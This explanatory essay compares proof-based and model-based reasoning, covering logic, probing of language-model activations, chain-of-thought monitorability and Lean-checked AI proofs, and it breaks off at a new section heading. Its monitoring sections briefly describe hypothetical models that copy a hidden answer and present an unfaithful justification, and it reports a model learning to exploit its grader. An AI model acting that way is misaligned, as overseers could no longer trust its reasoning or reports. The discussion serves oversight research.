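# Proof-based and model-based reasoning in language models, and how each can be checked

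## Proofs, models and where reasoning happens

Proof-based and model-based reasoning are two ways of getting from premises to a conclusion. In proof-based reasoning, a person writes down a series of statements, each following from earlier ones by a rule, until they reach the conclusion. In model-based reasoning, the person represents a situation that the premises describe and checks whether the conclusion is true in it. Logicians study both methods, engineers use both to check hardware and software, and psychologists disagree about which one people rely on in their heads.

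The distinction now matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers and safety researchers want to check this reasoning to catch wrong answers and misconduct, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the task. How much such checking can achieve depends on the kind of reasoning, and at least as much on where the reasoning takes place.

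### One argument, checked two ways

Suppose an operator knows three things about a water system:

1. If the pump is on, the valve is open.
2. If the valve is open, the tank fills.
3. The tank is not filling.

The operator concludes that the pump is off. One way to justify this is to apply modus tollens twice: from "if A then B" and "not B", infer "not A". Premises 2 and 3 give "the valve is not open". That result and premise 1 give "the pump is not on". A reader can check both steps without knowing anything about pumps, because the rule depends only on the form of the statements. A derivation is a sequence like this, in which every statement is a premise or follows from earlier ones by a stated or recognizable rule.

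The other way lists every possible situation instead of applying rules of inference. The pump is on or off, the valve is open or closed, and the tank is filling or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination is a situation model, a representation of one state of affairs in which each statement is true or false. An "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

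| Pump | Valve | Tank | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | open | filling | true | true | false |
| on | open | not filling | true | false | true |
| on | closed | filling | false | true | false |
| on | closed | not filling | false | true | true |
| off | open | filling | true | true | false |
| off | open | not filling | true | false | true |
| off | closed | filling | true | true | false |
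| off | closed | not filling | true | true | true |

All three premises are true only in the last row, where the pump is off, so the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true.

Now change the third premise to "the tank is filling", and let the operator conclude that the pump is on. Plenty of people would nod at this. But three rows now satisfy the premises, all of them with the tank filling: pump on and valve open, pump off and valve open, pump off and valve closed. Take the row with the pump off and the valve open. Perhaps somebody opened the valve by hand and water is running in from a reservoir uphill. Every premise holds and the conclusion is false. A situation model of this sort is a countermodel, and a single one shows that the conclusion does not follow. (The row with the valve closed is another; it may be raining into the tank.)

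The row with the pump on also satisfies the premises, but it doesn't prove the conclusion. An easy mistake with situation models is to build one plausible case, find the conclusion true in it, and stop. A single situation that fits the premises is enough to refute an argument if the conclusion is false in it, but to establish the conclusion the operator has to cover every situation that fits the premises.

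### Why the two methods agree

The pump argument needs only propositional logic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* describes as largely the study of connectives such as "and" and "or". First-order logic adds objects, their properties and relations, and the words "all" and "some". A situation model for first-order logic must therefore specify a collection of objects and which properties and relations hold among them. The collection can be infinite, so in general there is no finite table of cases to check.

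Even so, the two methods always agree on what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) presents this result in two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that every argument with a derivation is valid, so a conclusion that has a countermodel cannot be derived. Completeness, which Kurt Gödel proved, is the converse, that every valid argument has a derivation. Together they mean that a conclusion can be derived exactly when it has no countermodel. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not contradict this. It concerns particular theories, such as a set of axioms for arithmetic, that do not prove some sentence that is true of the ordinary whole numbers. That sentence is false in some other structures that satisfy the same axioms, and these are the countermodels that completeness requires.

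The two methods leave different evidence for a reader to check. The derivation of "the pump is off" is two lines long, and the reader checks it by matching each line to the rule. The table has eight rows, and the reader must check each one and make sure that none is missing. When the conclusion does not follow, the table provides better evidence, because a countermodel is a single row that anyone can check against the premises. A failed derivation doesn't show whether the argument is invalid or the person overlooked a step.

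For this reason, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, test whether a language model can construct a finite countermodel separately from whether it can judge an argument valid or invalid. Counterexamples and proofs can also be combined. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train language models to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and require each one to come with a formal proof that it is a counterexample, which the proof-checking program Lean 4 verifies.

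Soundness and completeness concern which proofs and models exist, not how to find them. Bonacina's *On Model-Based Reasoning* notes an asymmetry in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a derivation if there is one, though it may run forever if there is none. No comparable search exists for models. Bonacina gives this as the reason automated reasoning has traditionally focused on proofs. The asymmetry disappears in more restricted languages, where a program can always decide whether a set of statements has a model, but these languages can express less. Programs for them already combine the methods, using deduction to drive the search for a model and the partly built model to guide the deduction. Pnueli's *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification* reports a feeling among people who verify hardware and software designs that only a combination of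 the two approaches will cope with really large systems.

The word "model" has several meanings. A logician's model is an interpretation that makes given sentences true. A psychologist's mental model is something in a person's head, and an AI researcher's world model is whatever inside a system represents the state of its surroundings. "Situation model" covers all of these, provided there is a state of affairs against which one can test a statement. This condition excludes some so-called world models, because reasoning from a store of sentences is derivation. Kowalski, in *Logic without Model Theory*, warns that what AI researchers call a world model is often such a store, from which a system derives predictions, and he finds the term confusing because the store is purely syntactic.

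### Where the reasoning happens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at each position with information from the lists at earlier positions, then does a further calculation on each list separately. The resulting numbers are called activations. The model uses the activations from the last layer to score every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the stack again. The text it writes before its answer is its chain of thought, which becomes part of its input just as the user's question did.

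This loop affects where reasoning can happen. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chain of thought is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. A short inference may fit inside one pass, but a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion from complexity theory. A stack of layers of fixed depth cannot in general carry out a search whose number of steps grows with the problem, whereas a chain of thought can be as long as the problem requires. The argument covers language models of the usual design, but not systems built for latent reasoning, which pass lists of numbers instead of words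 from one step to the next.

A language model can reason in writing, which leaves a trace (any written record of intermediate steps), or internally, through computation in its activations that never becomes text. Outsiders do not always see the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from the summary that a company may release in its place, and from the explanation in the finished answer. A summary can leave out the hesitations and self-corrections in the trace and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

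To study internal reasoning, researchers rely heavily on probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict some fact from a language model's activations. The simplest kind computes

P(fact is true) = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on cases it was not trained on, the fact is there in the activations in an easily readable form. In an intervention, researchers change something in the activations, or in a written trace, and see whether the answer changes.

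Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) used both methods in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained a small transformer, the architecture used by nearly all current language models, on move-by-move solutions of Sudoku puzzles. Its input was only a sequence of placements, with no picture of the grid. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The activations therefore held a board state organized around the units that Sudoku's rules concern. To test whether the transformer used this board state, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the activations in 300 positions to encode the digit of the next move as already present in the relevant row, column and box. The transformer's preferred move changed in 99% of cases.

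The second experiment was needed because a probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that reads the sentiment of a text from a language model's twelfth layer. High accuracy supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since the information may be present but unused. Interventions also need care, because almost any disturbance will change some answers. Li, Ma and colleagues studied a language model that was looking for security flaws in code, and erased a direction in its activations that a probe had linked to identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while erasing random directions changed it in between 5 and 11. The difference is suggestive, but much smaller than the figure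 of 15 alone would imply.

The two distinctions, derivation or situation model and written or internal, give four combinations.

| | Derivation | Situation model |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The two lines of modus tollens | The eight-row table, or a simulated run in words: the pump starts, the valve opens, the level rises |
| Internal | One layer computes "valve closed", a later layer computes "pump off" from it, and neither step appears as text | The Sudoku board state that Kniazev and Fijalkow found in the activations |

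Good examples of internal derivation are the hardest to find, and the one in the table is hypothetical. The Sudoku transformer provides a partial example. Kniazev and Fijalkow found neurons in its last layer that each respond when exactly one digit remains possible for a particular cell, and that promote this digit as the next move. These neurons apply a rule of inference, though only for a single step, and they apply it to a board state, so this small system fits at least partly in both internal cells of the table.

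We may not always be able to tell which cell an internal process belongs in. Kowalski holds that both human and computer reasoning are best understood as derivation in an internal language. He compares the mind to a compiled program running on hardware, in which the statements its author wrote may be unrecognizable but remain the best description of what the program does. If he is right, failing to find anything like sentences in a model's activations would not rule out an internal derivation.

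To find out whether proofs are easier to check than situation models, one has to compare them in the same place, either both written out or both in activations. People often compare explicit proof with internal simulation instead, which sets the top left cell against the bottom right and changes two things at once. If the explicit proof turns out to be easier to check, that may be because it is a proof or only because it is explicit. The eight-row table is just as explicit, and a derivation that exists only in activations has no lines for a reader to match against a rule.

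### Valid, faithful and monitorable

Even with a written reasoning trace, "checking the reasoning" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing these meanings.

A step or an argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Validity depends only on the text, not on how the text was produced. In suitable domains, a program can test something close to validity. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on artificial school-mathematics problems for which the correct dependencies between quantities are known. Their checker verifies that each step uses only quantities already defined, that these are the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity to be found. A step that uses the wrong quantity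 fails even if that quantity happens to have the right value. However, the checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no fault in form or arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong dependencies.

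Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not show that the language model did no useful reasoning internally. They add that they did not measure whether the traces record the computation behind the answers, a property called faithfulness. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by altering a step in the trace that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the trace is weak evidence of how the model got there.

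A behavior is monitorable if a monitor (a person or program that reads the trace) can detect it better than a stated baseline, such as the same monitor without the trace. Monitorability is always relative to a particular monitor. It doesn't require the trace to be a full record, and Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a valuable safeguard without representing all of the reasoning.

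Variations on the pump example show that a trace can have some of these properties without others. Suppose the original question comes with a supervisor's note saying that the pump is off. The language model copies the answer from the note and then writes out the two lines of modus tollens. The trace is valid but not faithful, because the answer came from the note, and reading the trace doesn't help a monitor detect the copying.

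In the altered question, the tank is filling. The language model goes from "the tank is filling" to "the valve is open" to "the pump is on". These steps produce its answer, so changing the middle one changes the conclusion. The trace is faithful but invalid. A monitor that commits the same fallacy will accept the trace, so the error is not monitorable for that monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues found a similar case in their study of security flaws. A language model claimed that a character in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. A jury of three other language models, which had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops reading at that character. Over the 59 cases in the test, the jury's verdicts were right 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis correct would have scored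 53%. The experiment that erased a direction in the activations is relevant to whether the traces were faithful, but does not settle it.

A trace can also be monitorable without being valid or faithful. Suppose that the supervisor's note says the pump is on, and that the language model copies this and justifies it with a fallacious argument that never mentions the note. If these arguments are reliably longer than the model's ordinary reasoning, a monitor that uses length as a signal will catch the copying far more often than it would without the trace.

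How successful a monitor appears depends on the baseline. In another experiment, Li, Ma and colleagues gave language models factual questions with hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed under the hint from those that had not. The monitor did better than guessing but only as well as a simple rule that looked at nothing but the final answer, so the experiment gives no reason to think the trace contributed anything.

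## The case for written derivations

People who want language models to write derivations argue mainly that a reader can check each step separately. To check the first line of the pump derivation, "the valve is not open", a reader needs only premises 2 and 3 and the rule of modus tollens. Several readers can therefore share a long argument, or a program can check it line by line. If the conclusion does not follow, some line must fail, and the first failing line is where the mistake is. In the fallacious version of the pump example, the mistake is the move from "the tank is filling" to "the valve is open", because premise 2 states the conditional in the other direction. The reader also doesn't have to judge the writer's honesty or competence, because each line either follows from earlier lines or doesn't.

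A derivation in ordinary prose is harder to check than a formal proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can write machine-checkable proofs, starts from the observation that natural-language solutions can hide subtle errors, unstated assumptions and invalid steps that take people a long time to find. Checking only the final answer does not reveal these flaws, because invalid traces can accompany correct answers, as Puduppully and colleagues show. The case for written derivations is strongest where a program does the checking, because then nobody has to follow the argument to know that it holds.

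### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks each proof against its statement. Lean 4 is the one behind the results below. In Lean, the pump argument looks like this:

```
theorem pump_off (Pump Valve Tank : Prop)
    (h1 : Pump → Valve) (h2 : Valve → Tank) (h3 : ¬Tank) :
    ¬Pump :=
  fun p => h3 (h2 (h1 p))
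```

Everything before ":=" is the formal statement. It introduces three propositions, labels the premises h1, h2 and h3, and ends with the conclusion, "not Pump". The last line is the proof object. Lean treats a proof of "if A then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and it treats "not A" as "if A, then a contradiction". A proof of "not Pump" must therefore turn any proof that the pump is on into a contradiction. The last line starts by supposing such a proof, p. Applying h1 to p proves that the valve is open, applying h2 to that result proves that the tank fills, and applying h3 gives a contradiction.

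Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of rules, decides whether this derivation is right. Here it mostly needs the rule for applying a premise to a proof. The premise h1 takes a proof of Pump, and p is a proof of Pump, so the result is a proof of Valve. The kernel checks the other applications in the same way, compares the result with the stated conclusion, and accepts. Suppose a language model instead tries the fallacy, with "the tank is filling" as h3 and "the pump is on" as the conclusion. It might try to apply h2 to h3. But h2 takes a proof of Valve and h3 is a proof of Tank, so however confident the model's wording is, Lean rejects the file and reports the mismatch at that spot.

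Hardly anyone writes long proof objects by hand. People and language models instead use tactics, commands such as "simplify this" that run a program to build the object. A tactic may have bugs, and a language model may have chosen it by guesswork, but the kernel still has to accept the finished object. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) can therefore describe a proof that passes the kernel as guaranteed to establish its statement, even if no one reads the proof.

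A proof checked by Lean still requires some trust because it can rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry" instead, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom that, according to its documentation, can prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean automatically records which axioms each proof depends on, so a single command can list them and expose a leftover "sorry". A finished proof should normally show only three axioms. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one allows choosing an object from any collection known to be non-empty, and one makes related objects equal when a construction merges them. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write, reports only these three for all its main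 results.

Someone determined to cheat could go further, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. The person who wants the theorem proved writes its statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do no harm, and exports the proof object. It then replays that object through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

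Afterwards the user still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, comparator, the sandbox, and the wording of the statement, but not on the language model. Most of these are the same for every theorem, so each new user benefits from the scrutiny that earlier users gave them. The statement, however, is new every time, and a person has to judge whether it means what it should. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which publishes Lean certificates for its results, cautions that a file can compile and still prove something weaker than its author intended.

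### What language models can now prove

For decades, the obvious complaint about formal proof was that it took too much labor. Shankar's *Machine-Assisted Verification Using Theorem Proving and Model Checking* described theorem proving as completely general but in need of significant human guidance. Model checking, which explores the states of a system to see whether a property holds, was largely automatic but worked only for limited properties of small systems. Because it took less labor, engineers with deadlines had good reason to prefer model checking.

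Language models have removed much of that labor. Each ProofBench problem gives a language model a theorem stated in both ordinary language and Lean, and the model has to supply the proof. Experts wrote and reviewed the Lean statements. The 100 private problems come from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, from probability theory to algebraic geometry. The model has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, and to test partial proofs. Lean grades the result, and a proof that nearly works gets no credit.

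On October 29, 2026, four entrants had perfect scores: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialized system from the company Logical Intelligence. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5 each scored 99%. Sonnet 5.5 averaged $0.56 and about six minutes per problem. The February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26% on the same leaderboard. Low scores can be misleading, because DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored 16%, mainly because it kept working until its turns ran out.

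AlephProver's results illustrate why the writer's word doesn't matter. In a first run, the service reported that it had proved all 100 theorems. Lean accepted 99, and the remaining submission had a hole. A human grader reading a long argument in algebraic geometry might well have missed it. At Logical Intelligence's request, Vals AI ran the system again with a larger budget, and it produced the missing proof for $113.

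In scoring ProofBench, Vals AI accepts proofs that settle a step by running compiled code. These proofs depend on Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. An earlier version of the grader rejected them, which affected seven language models, each on one of two problems. Experts supply the formal statements, so ProofBench tests only whether a model can prove a theorem, not whether it can state one correctly.

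Language models have also handled problems much larger than those in textbooks. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, with several years of funding, to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the project in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines of verified code.

The Navier–Stokes result was a harder test of the argument about trust, because the theorem was new and the author had a lot to gain. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can: under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents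 found the proof while running on a language model that the public could not use. Formalization and verification took another 17 hours. Outsiders could examine the Lean file, but not the system or most of what it did to reach the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the Lean file the part that matters most, because anyone can check the mathematics without taking the company's word for it. The check covers only the Lean proof, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that the accompanying paper differs from it in places.

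### What the computer had not checked

The proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory was harder for outsiders to check. Physicists use the theory to describe forces between particles, and the first half of another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI's system produced a written proof on September 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company held the result back because of its length and complexity until the Lean version was complete, on October 16. OpenAI itself preferred to wait for Lean's kernel to check the proof before relying on the written version.

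OpenAI then gave the material to a committee of five physicists. Lean had already established that the formal theorem followed from its definitions, but it could not establish whether those definitions described Yang–Mills theory. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

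The comparison revealed a fault. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues say that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but it did not quite establish the announced theorem. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, and a kernel does not check this either.

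*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, disputes the committee's reading. It points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence proofs, which show that a sequence of approximations has a limit without establishing enough about what the limit is like. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. That is a serious charge, and rerunning Lean would not answer it. But the disagreement is about what the theorem amounts to, and both sides can read the same few definitions. Neither has to search a million lines of code for a bad inference, which avoids a lot of work for a result of this size.

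### Proofs that nobody understands

The Yang–Mills proof consists of about a million lines of Lean and 1,147 pages of prose, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee's admission about the prose: "we do not claim to fully understand". Critics of machine-checked proof see this as a loss that the check does not repair. Mathematicians have traditionally learned from a proof why a theorem is true and found methods in it to use elsewhere, and a certificate of validity provides neither the explanation nor the methods. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) firmly favors formalization as a way of illuminating a proof, by distilling every construction and argument until people and machines can read it equally well. It distinguishes this from the other common meaning of formalization, which is obtaining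 code that verifies the final statement and stopping there.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions, no longer hides authors' names from reviewers, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes these changes to AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area, or why anyone studied it. Such authors would probably be unable to answer questions about their own result. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the key ideas and main difficulties, allow AI help with the slides but not with the presenting, and permit reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected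 up to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list shows 1,665.

Defenders of formal proof can reply that the check was never meant to provide understanding, but that it makes understanding less risky to pursue. Without it, an expert facing 1,147 pages could spend months on an argument that fails on page 900. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) criticizes the AI companies and describes their recent papers as almost impenetrable to human minds, but it also reports that the mathematicians working through the Navier–Stokes proof know it is worth the effort because of the Lean check. A checked proof can also be a starting point for explanations. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanatory documents from it. The outcome was better still for the Exponential Time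 Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's system refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

This reply is a good one for mathematics, but it gives up part of the original case for written derivations, which was that a reader could examine each step. No person examines every step of a million-line derivation, so readers have only the assurance that they don't need to. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but much less useful to someone who wants to know why a language model recommended a treatment or altered a file, and who needs reasons that a person can weigh.

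### Steps in ordinary language

Most of what language models write is in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. Step-level supervision applies the same idea there, with a judge who grades every step of a chain of thought instead of only the final answer. The best-known early study is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution, and trained a grader to predict the labels. The grader's score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct,

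P(solution) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to step i. For each test problem, the grader picked the best of 1,860 candidate solutions. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

Under this formula, a grader that gives each step a 0.98 probability of being correct gives a 20-step solution only 0.67 and a 1,000-step solution almost zero. Lean's kernel, by contrast, checks long proofs as reliably as short ones.

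Human labels are expensive, so later researchers tried to generate them automatically. A common method has a language model continue from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that this works worse than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, because a continuation can reach the right answer after a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up on step-level grading while developing its *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to judge, and that the language model under training learns to exploit the grader. Later that year the company returned to the idea in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, with a grader that lists the faults in a proof and a second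 grader that checks whether those faults are real. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant can now do this checking. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* describes systems of agents that use the proof assistant's feedback to carry out and revise sequences of proof tasks.

Step-by-step grading by people works only if they can tell whether a short step follows. Mental logic, a theory that the psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips developed in separate versions, offers an explanation of how they can. It holds that people reason by applying mental inference rules one after another. Braine tied these rules to the meanings of words such as "if", "or" and "not". On this view, a written derivation resembles the reasoning its reader would do anyway.

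The theory predicts that an inference gets harder as it needs more rule applications, or harder ones. Modus ponens, which derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A", is one of the basic rules, but modus tollens is not. To get from "if the pump is on, the valve is open" and "the valve is not open" to "the pump is off", a person has to suppose that the pump is on, derive that the valve is open, and notice the contradiction, which is also how the Lean proof works. Modus tollens should therefore be harder, and experiments have repeatedly found that it is. Defenders also cite a 1984 study in which Braine, Reiser and Rumain asked people to rate the difficulty of short problems about letters on an imaginary blackboard. The number of steps, weighted by the difficulty of each rule, predicted the ratings well.

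This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rival theory of mental models also predicts that modus tollens is harder, and Braine thought that people use both methods. Experiments on people also don't show how language models reason, but they are relevant to how a derivation should be written if a person will check it. The two-line pump derivation uses modus tollens twice. If Braine and Rips are right, many readers would find it easier to check a longer version that supposes the pump is on and derives the contradiction step by step.

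## The case for reasoning with models of a situation

Philip Johnson-Laird, the psychologist behind the theory of mental models, thinks that people seldom apply rules of inference, and that they instead imagine what the premises describe and inspect the result. Someone who is told that the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the jug will say at once that the cup is left of the jug. Deriving this formally would take an unstated premise, that if one thing is left of a second and the second is left of a third, then the first is left of the third. Someone who imagines the three objects in a row can see the relation without that premise. *What are mental models?*, an introduction by supporters of the theory, gives the example of a ball on a table. Anyone can see from a picture of the scene that the table is underneath the ball. The formula onTop(ball, table) is only a string of symbols,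 so a reasoner with only the formula needs a rule that connects "on top of" with "underneath".

One argument for situation models is that someone who has represented a situation can answer questions that nobody had in mind when stating the premises. They can also use background knowledge without adding a premise for each fact. The same introduction gives the example "Jay is in Stockholm or he is in Sweden". An "or" normally leaves open which possibility is true, but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden concludes that Jay is in Sweden, because both possibilities put him there.

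Other people cannot check a picture that exists only in someone's head, so the rest of the case depends on writing the situation down. Ways to do this include tables, small mathematical structures and programs.

### Mental models and what they leave out

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea of reasoning with models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind runs small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that looks nothing like the sea or the moon. Craik still believed that deduction relied on verbal rules, but Johnson-Laird argued that it uses models too. In his theory, each mental model represents one possibility, and a conclusion follows if it holds in every model of the premises. To reject a conclusion, a person looks for a countermodel.

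The theory predicts that problems get harder as they require more models. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example in which A is left of B, and B is right of C. The orders A–C–B and C–A–B both fit, so the premises don't settle which of A and C is further left, and a person who stops at the first order will get this wrong. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that people are faster and more accurate when the premises yield a single model. They also point out that logic alone cannot predict what people will conclude, because any set of premises has infinitely many valid conclusions, most of them pointless, such as a premise repeated twice.

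The theory also predicts that people will make certain mistakes. According to the theory, people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false, which saves effort and usually does no harm. But when Johnson-Laird's group wrote a computer program that reasoned this way, it drew some invalid conclusions that looked right, which Johnson-Laird and Ragni call illusory inferences. They recall that the results first seemed to come from a bug in the program, but the error was in the programmer's own thinking.

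Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2024), in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, tested one on 80 undergraduates in Spain who had no training in logic. The students read two statements about a hand of cards and had to assume that one was true and the other false, without knowing which:

- If the hand contains a king, it contains an ace.
- If the hand does not contain a king, it contains an ace.

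Checking the four possible situations shows that there doesn't have to be an ace, even though it seems that there must be one, since there either is a king or isn't.

| King | Ace | First statement | Second statement | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | no |
| yes | no | false | true | yes |
| no | yes | true | true | no |
| no | no | true | false | yes |

Only two rows meet the condition that one statement is true and the other false, and neither contains an ace. So the correct answer is that there is no ace, but only 8% of the students gave it. 69% said that there is an ace, and 24% said that there may or may not be one. Their confidence averaged 4.22 out of 5, the same as on a matching control problem. They were capable of the task, because they got 83% of the control problems right, where representing only what is true leads to the correct answer.

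The 8% depends on how one reads "if". The table counts a conditional as true whenever its first part is false. Supporters of the suppositional theory, a rival account of conditionals, say people treat such a conditional as not applying. Suppose there is a king and an ace. On their reading, the first statement is true and the second doesn't apply, so the condition seems to be met and "there is an ace" is a sensible answer. Espino and colleagues tried to test the two theories against each other by rewording the statements with "only if". In logic, "A only if B" is equivalent to "if A, then B", but earlier experiments suggest that people think of two possibilities when they read "only if" and just one when they read "if". The most common answer changed to "there may or may not be an ace", which 64% chose. That supports mental models, although Espino and colleagues had to supply the suppositional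 theory's prediction themselves, because its supporters had made none for "only if". With "if and only if", the students split between two answers, a result neither theory had predicted.

Another illusion avoids the dispute because it contains no "if". Only one of two descriptions is true: either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching TV, or Mark is standing at the window and looking out at the garden. Suppose Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people in the experiment that Johnson-Laird and Ragni cite said that she must be watching TV. This doesn't follow, because the description of Mark may be the true one. The description of Jane would then be false, but she could still be kneeling by the fire and looking at something else.

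Mental logicians such as Lance Rips object that the theory still relies on rules. Something must build the models, merge those that come from different premises, and search for counterexamples, and a procedure that does this by manipulating symbols looks a lot like a system of inference rules. Johnson-Laird's side cites the illusions in reply. Johnson-Laird and Ragni argue that a formal rule that produced these errors would contradict the rules for valid inferences. Models that omit what is false produce them without any extra assumption. This reply is good but not decisive, because a person could also make these errors by applying sound rules to a misread premise. Johnson-Laird and Ragni also argue that one easy inference about possibilities takes some 40 steps in the simplest modal logic (a logic of "possibly" and "necessarily"). That argument is weak against Rips and Braine, who chose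 their rules to make easy inferences short.

Illusory inferences are awkward for the view that good reasoning uses models, since the theory explains them as failures of model-based reasoning. But that explanation also means such errors can be found by checking for omitted false cases. This is easier with a written table, where a missing row leaves a visible gap, than with a mental model, which gives no sign of the omission. *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them* (Johnson-Laird, 2024) presents a "model method" based on the theory and reports that it makes people's reasoning faster and more accurate.

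### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

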